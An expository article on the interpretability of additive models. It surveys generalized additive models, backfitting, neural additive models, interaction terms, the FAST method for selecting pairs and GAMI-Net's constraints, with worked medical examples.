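# How many functions and how many interacting covariates an additive model can have and still be understood

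## What an additive model is and what there is to read in it

An additive model is a statistical model that predicts a quantity by adding up functions, each of which depends on one or a few input variables. A hospital might use one to estimate a patient's risk of death from age, temperature and blood pressure, with a separate function for each. Statisticians call the input variables covariates (machine-learning researchers usually say features), and each function in the sum is called a term. Additive models are attractive because a reader can draw a term and inspect it apart from the rest. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) lists health and environmental research among the fields where such models have succeeded. This advantage shrinks as a model gains terms and as each term depends on more covariates, and researchers disagree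 about how many terms, and how many covariates per term, a model can have before nobody can follow it.

### From straight lines to curves

The simplest additive model is linear regression. For covariates $x_1, \dots, x_p$ it predicts

$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p,$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant and every other $\beta$ is the slope of a straight line. One extra year of age adds the same amount to the prediction at 30 as at 80. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, kept the sum and dropped the straight lines:

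$$s_0 + s_1(x_1) + \dots + s_p(x_p).$$

Each $s_j$ is a smooth function whose form the analyst does not fix in advance. Such a function of a single covariate is called a shape function and can be plotted as a curve. An extra year of age may now change the sum a great deal at 80 and hardly at all at 30. As in linear regression, if one covariate changes while the others stay fixed, the resulting change in the sum does not depend on the values of the others. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, bases the readability of these models on this property. A single curve therefore describes everything the model does with age.

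An additive model's curves are estimated by smoothing the data. For each observed value of a covariate, Hastie and Tibshirani's standard smoother takes the nearest data points on either side, fits a straight line through them, and records the line's height at that value. Joining these heights gives the curve. A wide enough neighbourhood gives the ordinary regression line, while the narrowest reproduces every data point, including the noise. With several covariates, the procedure fits one curve while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next, and repeats until the curves stop changing. Later researchers kept the sum but replaced the smoother, for instance with decision trees or, in neural additive models, with a small neural network for each term. Hastie and Tibshirani also shift each curve so that its average is zero. The constant is then the overall average, and the height of the age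 curve at 80 is a departure from it.

A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a sum of curves can fall outside that range. A link function solves this by connecting the sum, or score, to the predicted quantity through a fixed transformation. For yes-or-no outcomes, Hastie and Tibshirani set the score equal to the log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the probability. Suppose the constant is −2, the age term is 1.2 for a patient of 80, and a fever adds 0.3. The score is then −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 38 per cent; without the fever it would be 31 per cent. For a patient of 40 whose age term is −0.8, the same fever raises the probability from 5.7 to 7.6 per cent. A fever's contribution of 0.3 to the score therefore raises the probability by about seven percentage points for the older patient and two for the younger.

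The curves add up on the scale of the score, so reading them as probabilities is a mistake. The choice of scale also affects whether two covariates interact. For example, the product $g(x_1)\,h(x_2)$ is not a sum of a curve in $x_1$ and a curve in $x_2$ when both factors vary, but if both are positive, its logarithm is the sum $\log g(x_1) + \log h(x_2)$.

### Terms that depend on several covariates

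Some effects cannot be split into a separate function for each covariate on any convenient scale. If a drug helps the young and harms the old, adding a curve for age to a value for the drug cannot reproduce that pattern, because the drug then shifts every patient's score by the same amount. The model needs an interaction term, which is a function of two or more covariates jointly. The order of a term is the number of covariates in it, and the order of a model is the order of its highest-order term.

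Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, give the general form. Let $S$ be a subset of the $d$ covariates and $x_S$ the values of the covariates in it. An additive model with terms up to order $n$ is

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\},\; |S| \le n} f_S(x_S).$$

The empty subset supplies the constant. With three covariates and no limit on order, the sum in full is

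$$f_\emptyset + f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_{12} + f_{13} + f_{23} + f_{123}.$$

Hastie and Tibshirani's model ends with $f_3$. *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (Köhler, Rügamer and Schmid, 2024) plots terms in one covariate as curves and terms in two as heat maps or contour plots, and counts all higher-order terms among the less interpretable parts of a model.

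Without a limit on $n$, every function of $d$ covariates is an additive model of order $d$, because the term that contains all the covariates can be the function itself and the other terms can be zero. A deep neural network is an additive model in this sense, with a single unreadable term. Bordt and von Luxburg note that the same function can also be divided into terms in many other ways.

An additive model can be hard to understand even if its order is low and each of its terms is simple. Gradient boosting, a standard method for tabular data, adds up many small decision trees, each of them easy to follow. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, call the resulting sum of hundreds of terms effectively opaque, but many of those terms can be merged. If every tree splits on only one covariate, the analyst can merge all the trees for age into one curve and all those for temperature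 into another, leaving one curve per covariate. Trees that split on several covariates leave interaction terms after merging. The model's readability therefore depends on the number and order of the terms that remain once all those on the same covariates have been merged.

### How fast the terms multiply

Both quantities grow quickly. With $d$ covariates there are $\binom{d}{k}$ possible terms of order $k$. The table gives the figures for ten covariates, assuming the reader divides each covariate into ten levels.

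| Order | Possible terms | Values in one term | Values in all terms of that order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 45 | 100 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 120 | 1,000 | 120,000 |

Ten covariates allow 1,023 terms of all orders, not counting the constant, and each further covariate roughly doubles the total. Twenty covariates allow 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and just over a million terms in total. If each covariate has ten levels, a single third-order term contains as many values as a hundred curves, and printing it takes ten heat maps, one for each level of the third covariate.

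The amount of data also limits how many terms a model can have. *LIT-LVM* (2025), a paper on regression with interaction terms, warns that the possible pairs often outnumber the observations, so a model with all of them can fit noise even under the usual penalties. Analysts therefore tend to select terms. A sparse model has few of the terms its covariates allow. With selection, the number of terms no longer depends only on how many covariates may interact in each term. From the same ten covariates, one analyst may keep ten curves and three pairs, and another may keep four curves and one triple. It is not obvious which model is easier to read.

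The grid also sometimes overstates the difficulty, because it measures how much a term could contain. For example, a small decision tree with three successive yes-or-no questions, each about a different covariate, sorts all patients into four groups. The tree's function has order three and fills a thousand cells, but those cells contain only four different numbers. Räz uses small trees to argue against defining interpretability by the degree of interaction alone, because they can contain high-order interactions and still be easy to grasp if those interactions are very simple.

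### What "understanding" can mean

Whether thirteen terms are too many depends on what the reader wants to do with them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the word, and distinguished several meanings. One is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. For an additive model, this means reading one value from each term, adding the values and applying the link function. A model with ten curves requires ten readings, or 55 if it also includes all 45 pairs, and 175 if it includes all 120 triples as well.

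The number of covariates in each term hardly matters for this purpose, because looking up a value in a table of a thousand cells is still one lookup. Lipton similarly observes that a decision tree can be enormous while the path to any one prediction stays short, and suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. A linear model with enough covariates fails by either measure, and Lipton concludes that it may be less transparent than a compact neural network. What counts as a reasonable time is subjective. Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude, which is still a wide range for deriving a maximum number of terms.

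Decomposability, another of Lipton's meanings, requires that each input, parameter and calculation have its own intuitive explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the term, and lists shape functions among the parts that a person should be able to analyse independently. A curve for age meets this requirement easily if, say, risk climbs slowly until 60 and steeply afterwards. Sixty such curves meet it too, because each is explained separately. The order of the terms matters more than their number, because an explanation of a triple has to describe how the joint effect of two covariates shifts with the third. The covariates must also mean something, since even a clean curve over an anonymised or heavily engineered covariate explains nothing.

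Räz wants a more global kind of understanding, which the paper calls functional interpretability. It means understanding how the whole function behaves across its inputs, rather than explaining one prediction or the machinery inside. Following earlier work on scientific understanding, Räz treats two abilities as signs of it: changing the inputs and reasoning about the result, or predicting the result's general character without calculating. A reader comes to understand an additive model this way in two stages. The form of the sum shows which covariates act alone and which act together, and the plots then show the shape of each contribution. A reader could explain each of sixty curves and still not understand how the whole function behaves, and Räz accepts Lipton's point that this can happen even with linear models when they have many covariates.

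Räz finds that the degree of this understanding depends on the number of covariates, the size of the model, how freely the individual curves can bend, and the degree and complexity of the interactions. Because a gain on one can offset a loss on another, Räz doubts that a single scale exists, let alone a principled threshold on it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reach a similar position from a practical standpoint. They define an interpretable model by constraints that vary by domain, and they treat sparsity as one common component of interpretability, not as the same thing. For tabular data, though, they generally prefer models whose full calculations a person can understand. That preference is close to simulatability, so it limits the number of terms more strictly than decomposability does.

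All these senses concern understanding the model, which is different from understanding the world through it. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which a model of death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did survive more often, because they received more aggressive treatment. In an additive model the asthma term would consist of two numbers, and a reader who saw that the number for patients with asthma was lower would have understood the model correctly. The reader would still be wrong to infer that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and a hospital that relied on the model to decide who needs urgent care would withdraw the treatment that produced the pattern.

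Lipton and Räz classify such problems differently. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity, and counts this against a naive faith in decomposability. Räz agrees that the problem is real but treats it as a matter of understanding the world with a model, and holds that people need a clear notion of understanding a given function in any case. Räz's distinction is more useful for setting a limit on the number and order of terms, because a term can be perfectly legible and still be false about the world. Legibility does help people understand the world with a model, since a physician can object to the asthma term only after finding it.

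### Four views on the limit

Researchers have not agreed on how many covariates can interact before an additive model stops being interpretable. Bordt and von Luxburg report that researchers often consider models of order one, two and three interpretable, while *Additive Models Explained* (2025) describes high-order interactions as widely used in additive models. There are four competing views on what keeps a model understandable. The strictest is that each function should depend on one covariate, so that a set of curves is the entire model. The second is that functions of two covariates are also acceptable, because people can read a heat map as well as a curve. The third is that larger interactions are acceptable if the model contains few of them. The fourth is that even a short sum of simple terms can mislead, because different sets of terms can give the same predictions, and a reader who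 sees only one set may mistake its curves for facts about the model.

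## The view that each function should depend on one covariate

Under the strictest view, an additive model may contain only shape functions, each of which depends on one covariate. A model with sixty covariates can then have up to sixty curves, but no term in which two covariates act jointly. The main argument for this restriction is that the effect of one covariate does not depend on the values of the others, a property that Räz emphasises and that Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani had pointed out in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models* (1989).

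### Reading a change off one curve

Suppose a covariate $x_j$ changes from $a$ to $b$ while the others stay fixed. The constant and all the other terms have the same value before and after, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{score}(x_j = b) - \text{score}(x_j = a) = f_j(b) - f_j(a).$$

When each function depends on one covariate, the effect of changing that covariate on the prediction does not depend on the values of the other covariates, but it does depend on the covariate's starting value. Shalizi (2015), in *Additive Models*, a chapter of lecture notes, considers this dependence on the starting value an advantage, since the effect of a change usually depends on the starting point in reality too.

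If changing any covariate shifts the score by an amount that depends only on that covariate, the model must be of order 1. Suppose we start with a reference patient and change the covariates one at a time until they match another patient's. The second patient's score is then the reference score plus one shift per covariate. Each shift depends on only one covariate, so the model is a sum of curves.

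Consider a risk score with a constant of −2 and three curves, with these heights at selected values:

| Curve | One value | Another value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.8 at 40 | 1.2 at 80 | 2.0 |
| Temperature | −0.1 at 37 °C | 0.2 at 39 °C | 0.3 |
| Systolic blood pressure | −0.2 at 120 mmHg | 0.9 at 90 mmHg | 1.1 |

A patient of 80 with a temperature of 37 °C and a blood pressure of 120 has a score of −2 + 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.2 = −1.1, or a 25 per cent risk of death. If the blood pressure falls to 90, the score rises by 1.1 to 0 and the risk rises to 50 per cent. A feverish patient of 40 with a blood pressure of 120 has a score of −2.8. The same fall also raises this score by 1.1, and the risk rises from 6 to 15 per cent. The odds triple in both cases, because adding 1.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{1.1} \approx 3$. A physician can therefore state the effect of the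 fall on the odds without knowing anything else about the patient.

When each function depends on one covariate, the effects of several changes add up. A fever and the fall in blood pressure together add 1.4, whichever comes first. The blood pressure with the lowest risk is also the same for every patient. A program that checks whether a few covariates are enough to determine a decision can find the worst case for each remaining curve separately, which makes guaranteed explanations faster to compute.

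The shape of a curve can also be informative in itself. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (Chang, 2026) argues that medical researchers need to know whether risk rises steadily with a biomarker, jumps at a threshold or is lowest in the middle of the range, because the shape guides follow-up studies. A classifier that mixes all the biomarkers together does not directly show this, even if it is more accurate.

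### The statistical case

A legible curve is of little use if there are too few data to determine its shape, and order 1 helps here too. In *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, Stone (1985) studied the sum of one-covariate curves with the smallest mean squared distance from the true function. He showed that, under a common smoothness assumption, the error in estimating these curves shrinks at the same rate as the sample grows, however many covariates there are, and that this rate is the best possible even for one covariate.

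Shalizi explains what happens without the restriction. Suppose an analyst estimates an unrestricted function of $p$ covariates by averaging the outcomes of similar patients, where "similar" means within a distance $h$ on every covariate. The share of patients who qualify is proportional to $h^p$. If the window covers a tenth of the range of each covariate, about one patient in ten qualifies when there is one covariate, and one in ten billion when there are ten independent ones. A wider window includes more patients but blurs the function. With $n$ patients, the squared error from blurring and the error from noise are together proportional to

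$$h^4 + \frac{1}{n h^p},$$

leaving out constant factors. The best window width is proportional to $n^{-1/(p+4)}$, and the error then shrinks as $n^{-4/(p+4)}$.

| | One covariate, or any number in a model of order 1 | Ten covariates, no restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Error shrinks as | $n^{-4/5}$ | $n^{-2/7}$ |
| Data needed to halve the error | 2.4 times as much | 11 times as much |
| Data needed to cut it to a tenth | 18 times as much | 3,200 times as much |

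By the same formula, matching the precision of 100 observations of one covariate takes about 400,000 observations of ten.

The number of curves does not affect the exponent, but it does affect the error bound. *Additive model pros and cons*, another set of lecture notes, finds that in Stone's result the bound on each curve's error grows in proportion to the number of covariates. If most of the true curves are zero, a suitable method can make the bound proportional to the number of nonzero curves instead. Sparsity therefore makes an additive model easier to estimate as well as easier to read.

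Stone's result supports low order more strongly than it supports order 1. For a function of two covariates, Shalizi's formula gives a rate of $n^{-2/3}$, which is much closer to the rate for one covariate than to the rate for ten. Stone's result also concerns the error relative to the closest additive approximation. If the true function contains interactions, collecting more data does not reduce the gap between it and that approximation.

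### Backfitting

Backfitting is the procedure by which Hastie and Tibshirani fit one curve at a time. They credit it to Friedman and Stuetzle (1981), and it has five steps:

1. Set the constant to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Take the first covariate. From each observed outcome, subtract the constant and the current heights of all the other curves. The remainder is the partial residual.
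3. Smooth the partial residuals against this covariate, and use the result as its new curve.
4. Shift the new curve so that its average over the data is zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other covariates, then return to the first. Stop when a full round barely changes the curves.

Suppose the outcome is the length of a hospital stay, which averages seven days, and one patient stayed for twelve. If the temperature curve currently accounts for one extra day and the blood pressure curve for two, the partial residual for age is 12 − 7 − 1 − 2 = 2 days. If the other curves were correct, the average partial residual at each age would be the height of the age curve. The curves are wrong at first, but each round corrects every curve using the current estimates of the others. Buja and colleagues show that backfitting is a version of the Gauss–Seidel method, which solves simultaneous equations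 by updating one unknown at a time. They prove that it converges for a class of smoothers that includes cubic smoothing splines, which are among the most common.

Because the curves are fitted together, each one is adjusted for the other covariates. Buja and colleagues illustrate this with 330 measurements of ozone in the air. One covariate was the height at which a layer of warm air begins, and another was the temperature there. The curve for height looked quite different when they included temperature than when they smoothed ozone against height alone. The two covariates are negatively correlated, and Buja and colleagues suggest that height may stand in for temperature when temperature is left out.

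Yes-or-no outcomes need an outer loop, because the curves add up on the log-odds scale and the log-odds of a single observed outcome are infinite. Hastie and Tibshirani start from the current score and probability $p$ for each patient and replace the outcome $y$, which is 0 or 1, with

$$z = \text{score} + \frac{y - p}{p(1-p)}.$$

They ran backfitting on $z$, weighting each patient by $p(1-p)$, then recomputed the scores and repeated the process. They used this method to model five-year survival among 306 breast cancer patients from age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes. The curves accounted for 13 per cent of the deviance, a measure of the variation to be explained, compared with 7 per cent for straight lines.

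### Neural additive models

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, replaced the smoothers with neural networks. An ordinary neural network mixes all the covariates in its first layer. In a neural additive model, each covariate has its own small subnetwork, which receives only that covariate and outputs one number. The model adds these numbers to a constant and applies the link function. In one of the two designs that Agarwal and colleagues tested, each subnetwork has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, or about 6,400 weights per covariate.

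Nobody can read 6,400 weights, but a subnetwork has one input and one output, so an analyst can run it on every age from 18 to 100 and plot the results. The height of the plot at each age is the number the model adds to the sum. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call the plots "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction", in contrast to explanations that approximate a black-box model after training. The plots describe each term exactly as a whole, but the calculations inside the subnetwork remain opaque, so the model fails Lipton's requirement that every parameter have an intuitive explanation. It does much better on Räz's functional interpretability, which concerns the function's behaviour rather than the calculations that produce it.

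Training adjusts all the subnetworks together. For each batch of patients, the computer calculates the predictions, compares them with the outcomes and works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error. This last step is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. For a yes-or-no outcome and the usual loss function, the gradient for a weight $\theta$ in subnetwork $k$ is, for one patient and before any penalties,

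$$(p - y)\,\frac{\partial f_k(x_k)}{\partial \theta}.$$

The factor $p - y$ is the whole model's error, so it is the same for every subnetwork. Each curve therefore adjusts to what the others leave unexplained, as in backfitting, but here all the curves change a little at every step.

Networks this flexible can fit noise, so the training objective also penalises large weights and large outputs. The output penalty keeps a curve near zero unless the data support something else. Training also switches off random units, and sometimes entire subnetworks. Dropping whole subnetworks helps spread an effect across correlated covariates instead of assigning it arbitrarily to one. After training, Agarwal and colleagues centre each curve at zero, as in backfitting. They also train many copies of the model and plot their curves together to show where they differ.

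A model of deaths in intensive care has 17 covariates. One curve was flat, and the other 16 fit in a single figure, which the model's developers reviewed with a doctor. The curve for a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood had an odd dip at 332. Most patients had never had this measurement, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Doctors often skip the measurement when a patient's oxygen uptake seems healthy, so the dip reflected the lower risk of those patients. An analyst can correct such a flaw by redrawing one curve.

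Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar edit for a model that predicts reoffending and assigns Black defendants a higher risk. Setting the race curve to zero removes race's direct contribution without shifting the average score. They advise keeping race in the model during training, because correlated covariates might otherwise absorb its effect. Both edits are simple because each covariate appears in only one term. If the model also had a joint term for race and age, the analyst would have to change that term too.

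Agarwal and colleagues leave out interactions to keep their paper focused, not as a matter of principle. They suggest that a few crucial interactions could make the model more expressive while keeping it intelligible.

### Later changes to the design

Real curves sometimes jump, for instance at a blood pressure where doctors start treatment, and ordinary networks tend to smooth out the jumps. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed a unit that computes $e^{w}(x - b)$ before its activation function, so that a modest weight $w$ can produce a very steep slope. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, report that standard units seemed to perform better in later work. They also describe a Bayesian version that estimates the uncertainty of each curve, and neural basis models, in which all the curves are weighted sums of a shared set of functions.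 Sharing makes the model much smaller, but each covariate still has one curve, so people read the model in the same way.

Other designs limit the number of curves, which restricting interaction order does little to control. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026), the analyst sets the number of curves below the number of covariates, and training selects a covariate for each curve.

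An order-1 model does not require a separate subnetwork for each covariate. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) trains a single ordinary-sized network and derives each curve by varying one covariate while holding the others at their averages. The model is the sum of these curves. Its test error was 0.376, compared with 0.388 for a standard neural additive model and 0.380 for separate networks fitted by backfitting. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) instead builds each term, here a function of two inputs, from several subnetworks. The subnetworks' contributions can partly cancel, and their roles may differ from one fit to the next, so only their sum is worth interpreting.

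*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) relaxes the restriction that each function depends on one covariate. Each covariate has several small networks, and a gating mechanism weights their outputs according to context. The model still adds up one contribution per covariate, but that contribution can depend on the other covariates. The effect of moving a covariate from $a$ to $b$ is therefore no longer $f(b) - f(a)$ for a single curve $f$.

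### What single curves miss

The cost of order 1 is clearest with exclusive-or, a rule that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose patients recover if they take exactly one of two drugs:

| | Without drug B | With drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Without drug A | 0 | 1 |
| With drug A | 1 | 0 |

If a quarter of the patients fall into each cell, half of them recover whether or not they take drug A, and the same is true of drug B. Both shape functions are therefore flat, and the best model of order 1 predicts a 50 per cent chance of recovery for everyone, however many patients it is trained on. The plots describe this model exactly, but a reader would conclude from them that neither drug matters. The model misses the true rule even though that rule is easy to understand and can be stated in one short sentence.

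Most interactions have some effect on the single-covariate curves. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) shows that the rules "both conditions hold" and "at least one condition holds" are each an exclusive-or combined with separate effects of the two conditions. Suppose recovery requires both drugs, again with equal numbers in each cell. In the best additive model on the probability scale, each drug raises the probability of recovery by 0.5, and the model accounts for two-thirds of the variance. A reader could conclude from its curves that either drug helps on its own, but neither does.

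The curves also depend on which patients are in the data. Under the exclusive-or rule, suppose that 80 per cent of patients at one hospital take drug B, whether or not they take drug A. Drug A then helps 20 per cent of patients and harms 80 per cent, so its curve falls by 0.6. At another hospital, where only 20 per cent take drug B, the curve for drug A rises by 0.6, although the drugs work in the same way at both hospitals.

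Correlated covariates make this harder to untangle. Zhang and colleagues study the function

$$\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2,$$

where the two covariates have a correlation of 0.9. Written this way, the separate terms slope downwards and the interaction rises. But $\min(x_1, x_2)$ equals half the sum of the covariates minus half the distance between them, so the best straight-line fit slopes upwards by 0.4 in each covariate. Zhang and colleagues trained neural additive models on such data with a penalty that discourages correlation between the curves' outputs. The correlation fell as they strengthened the penalty, but the outputs remained related in a nonlinear way, and it was still hard to tell what either covariate contributed.

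Similar problems can arise with ordinary data. In Agarwal and colleagues' model of Californian house prices, the longitude curve jumps near the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles. Because the curve depends on longitude alone, it adds as much to the price of a house in the desert due north of Los Angeles as to one in the city. The latitude curve cannot fix this, since any correction it makes applies at every longitude. Shalizi also models Californian prices with separate curves for latitude and longitude, and remarks that separate contributions make little sense for these two variables.

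To include an interaction without adding a surface to the model, Hastie and Tibshirani suggest combining two covariates into a new one, such as their product, and fitting a curve to it. Body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, is a familiar example of such a covariate. The curve is easy to read if the new covariate means something to the reader, but the analyst has to know in advance how the original covariates combine.

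## The view that pairs of covariates can be read as well

A term that can use two covariates avoids both failures of single curves. The exclusive-or rule for two drugs fits in a table with four cells, and a joint function of latitude and longitude is a map of house prices, on which Los Angeles can be expensive and the desert to its north cheap. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore proposed models of order 2. They argue that people can draw a term with two covariates as a heat map, with one covariate along each side and a colour at every point for the value of the term. The heat map contains the whole function, just as a curve does, so they conclude that a model made up of curves and heat maps is still intelligible.

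A two-dimensional plot has no axis left for a third covariate. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers usually stop at pairs to keep models interpretable and because the number of terms grows so fast. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, also believe that larger interactions are rarer in practice. Lou and colleagues' results are consistent with that belief. On many of their ten datasets, models with no interactions larger than pairs predicted about as well as random forests, which can contain interactions of any order.

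Some pairwise effects are also easy to explain. In Yang and colleagues' model of hourly bicycle rentals, the curve for the hour peaks at about 8 am and 5 pm, and one of the more important pairs combines the hour with whether it is a working day. We would expect this pair to matter if commuters cause the peaks, because the peaks should then be missing on days off.

The explainable boosting machine, a widely used implementation, builds each term from many shallow decision trees. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) describes the model as having a curve for every covariate and a term for each of the most important pairs, which an algorithm called FAST selects.

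### Reading a heat map in slices

For a single prediction, a heat map adds one lookup. In an example from *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026), two curves contribute −0.36 and 0.13, and a heat map contributes 0.25. With a constant of zero, the score is 0.02 and the probability is 50.5 per cent. Without the heat map, the probability would be 44 per cent.

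Understanding the whole heat map takes longer, but it is easier one row or column at a time. Each row or column fixes one covariate and is an ordinary curve in the other. If one covariate has only two values, the heat map is two curves.

Suppose a model of death from pneumonia has a constant of −2 and a cancer term that is 0.6 for patients with cancer and −0.1 for the others. At every age, one patient in seven has cancer. The table gives the age curve, the interaction term for age and cancer, and the resulting scores.

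| | Age 40 | Age 60 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age curve | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Interaction term, no cancer | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Interaction term, cancer | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Score, no cancer | −3.0 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Score, cancer | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

At age 40, the interaction term is 0.7 higher with cancer than without. Cancer's own term adds another 0.7, so cancer raises the score by 1.4 and quadruples the odds of death. At 60, the interaction term is the same with or without cancer, so cancer only doubles the odds. At 80, the interaction term is 0.7 lower with cancer, which cancels cancer's own term, so cancer makes no difference to the odds.

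Mistakes are easier to make when reading along a row. For patients with cancer, the score rises by 0.8 between ages 40 and 80, because the age curve rises by 2.0 while the interaction term falls from 0.6 to −0.6. Someone who looked only at the heat map might conclude that these patients' risk falls with age, because the heat map contains only what the two single terms leave out. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which uses such a model to detect storm-cloud tops in satellite images, treats the pairs as a correction to the simpler model because training fits them to the errors that remain after the curves.

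The same caution applies to a heat map in Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In their pneumonia model, the interaction term for age and cancer is highest for the youngest cancer patients and declines with age, but it rises with age for patients without cancer. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to the difference between childhood and adult cancers. The model's age curve is flat up to 50, so it does not offset the decline before that age. Between 50 and 86, the curve rises by about 0.6, and the heat map's whole colour scale spans only 0.7, so the rise may largely cancel the decline.

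### How FAST chooses the pairs

The pneumonia data have 46 covariates and therefore 1,035 possible pairs. Ideally, Lou and colleagues would add pairs one at a time. They would fit the model, fit a function of each remaining pair to its errors, add the pair that reduces the errors most, refit everything and repeat until accuracy stopped improving. With many covariates this takes too long, so they rank the pairs only once, using a crude substitute for each function. FAST is the name of the ranking method, which makes up steps 3 to 5 of the shorter procedure:

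1. Fit the best model that contains only curves.
2. Subtract its predictions from the outcomes to get the residuals.
3. For each pair, cut the range of both covariates in two, which divides the heat map into four quadrants. Predict the average residual in each quadrant, and add up the squared errors that remain.
4. Try every position of the two cuts and keep the lowest total.
5. Rank the pairs by these totals, lowest first.
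6. Take the best $K$ pairs and fit a full function for each to the residuals, leaving the curves as they are.

Lou and colleagues chose $K$ based on the available computing power. Caruana and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, testing different values on data held out from the fitting.

Suppose 400 patients follow the exclusive-or rule, with 100 in each cell. The best curves predict 0.5 for everyone, so each residual is 0.5 or −0.5 and the squared residuals add up to 100. One cut per drug divides the patients into four quadrants, and predicting the average residual in each quadrant reduces the total to zero. Pairing drug A with an irrelevant covariate instead leaves the total near 100. FAST therefore ranks the pair of drugs first, even though both drugs' curves are flat.

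Four quadrants can also understate an interaction. Suppose the residuals alternate between 1 and −1 on a four-by-four checkerboard, with equal numbers of patients in each square. A full function of the two covariates would remove all the squared error, but the best two cuts remove only a ninth of it.

In return, FAST is very quick. It groups the values of each covariate into bins and keeps running totals, so it can evaluate every position of the cuts for a pair with one pass through the data. In a test with 10,000 observations of ten covariates, FAST ranked all the pairs in less than a second, while a more accurate method took almost a week. FAST put ten of the test function's 11 true pairs at the top and ranked the eleventh below a false one.

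The ranking is much less reliable when there are many covariates. With 100 covariates (4,950 pairs), Lou and colleagues needed a million or more observations for an average precision above 0.7, where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one. Correlated covariates also cause errors. If $x_1$ interacts with $x_2$, and $x_6$ is almost a copy of $x_1$, then $x_6$ also seems to interact with $x_2$. Lou and colleagues found that the weight of such a false pair shrank quickly once they fitted the candidate pairs together, so they are willing to include a few.

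Lou and colleagues included every pair in their models for the six datasets with the fewest covariates, and the top 1,000 pairs for the others. Each heat map may be readable, but the argument that a pair can be understood because it can be drawn doesn't limit how many pairs a model can have. They suggest ranking the terms by their standard deviation over the data so that readers can concentrate on the largest.

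Researchers still use FAST as the standard of comparison. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) probe a large network pretrained on tabular data to find the combinations of covariates that most often affect its predictions jointly. They then add these combinations to an explainable boosting machine. They compared nine selection methods on 79 small datasets, with one to eight interactions per model. On the regression tasks, their method had an average rank of 3.5, against 4.6 for FAST. Their method can also select triples, which FAST cannot, so better pairs may not account for the whole gain.

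Jia and colleagues also measured how much the selection depends on the sample. When FAST used 400 observations instead of 500, only about 60 per cent of the eight interactions it selected stayed the same. Several of the heat maps in such a model might therefore have been different if the analyst had collected a fifth less data.

### GAMI-Net's three constraints

An explainable boosting machine has a curve for every covariate, however weak its effect. GAMI-Net, a neural version by Yang and colleagues, is more selective. It computes each curve with a small one-input network and each heat map with a two-input network, and it imposes three constraints on these terms.

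To keep the number of terms small, the program trains all the curves, ranks them by the variance of their output, and adds them to an empty model one at a time, largest first, while tracking the error on held-out data. It keeps the smallest number of curves that brings the error within 1 per cent of the lowest. It then trains at most 20 pairs, chosen by FAST's ranking method, and prunes them in the same way.

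A pair can enter only if at least one of its covariates has kept its curve. Statisticians call this rule weak heredity, while strong heredity requires both covariates to have curves. In a test with 100 covariates, of which six kept their curves, weak heredity reduced the number of candidate pairs from 4,950 to 579. Yang and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of published experiments in support of the principle.

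Exclusive-or is the exception, because both drugs have flat curves, so the program would prune both and never consider the pair. Yang and colleagues found that dropping the heredity rule made no significant difference to accuracy. But every interacting covariate in their artificial test function also had an effect of its own, so the test could not have revealed this problem.

Finally, the pairs must stay distinct from the curves. Otherwise part of the age effect could move from the age curve into a heat map without changing any prediction. For a curve $h_j$ and an interaction term $f_{jk}$, training penalises

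$$\Omega = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_j(x_{ij})\, f_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})\right|,$$

where $i$ runs over the $n$ patients. Yang and colleagues call this constraint marginal clarity. In the age and cancer example $\Omega$ is zero, because the interaction term averages zero at every age. At 40, for instance, six patients with −0.1 offset one with 0.6. The last stage of training adjusts all the remaining networks together, with this penalty still in place.

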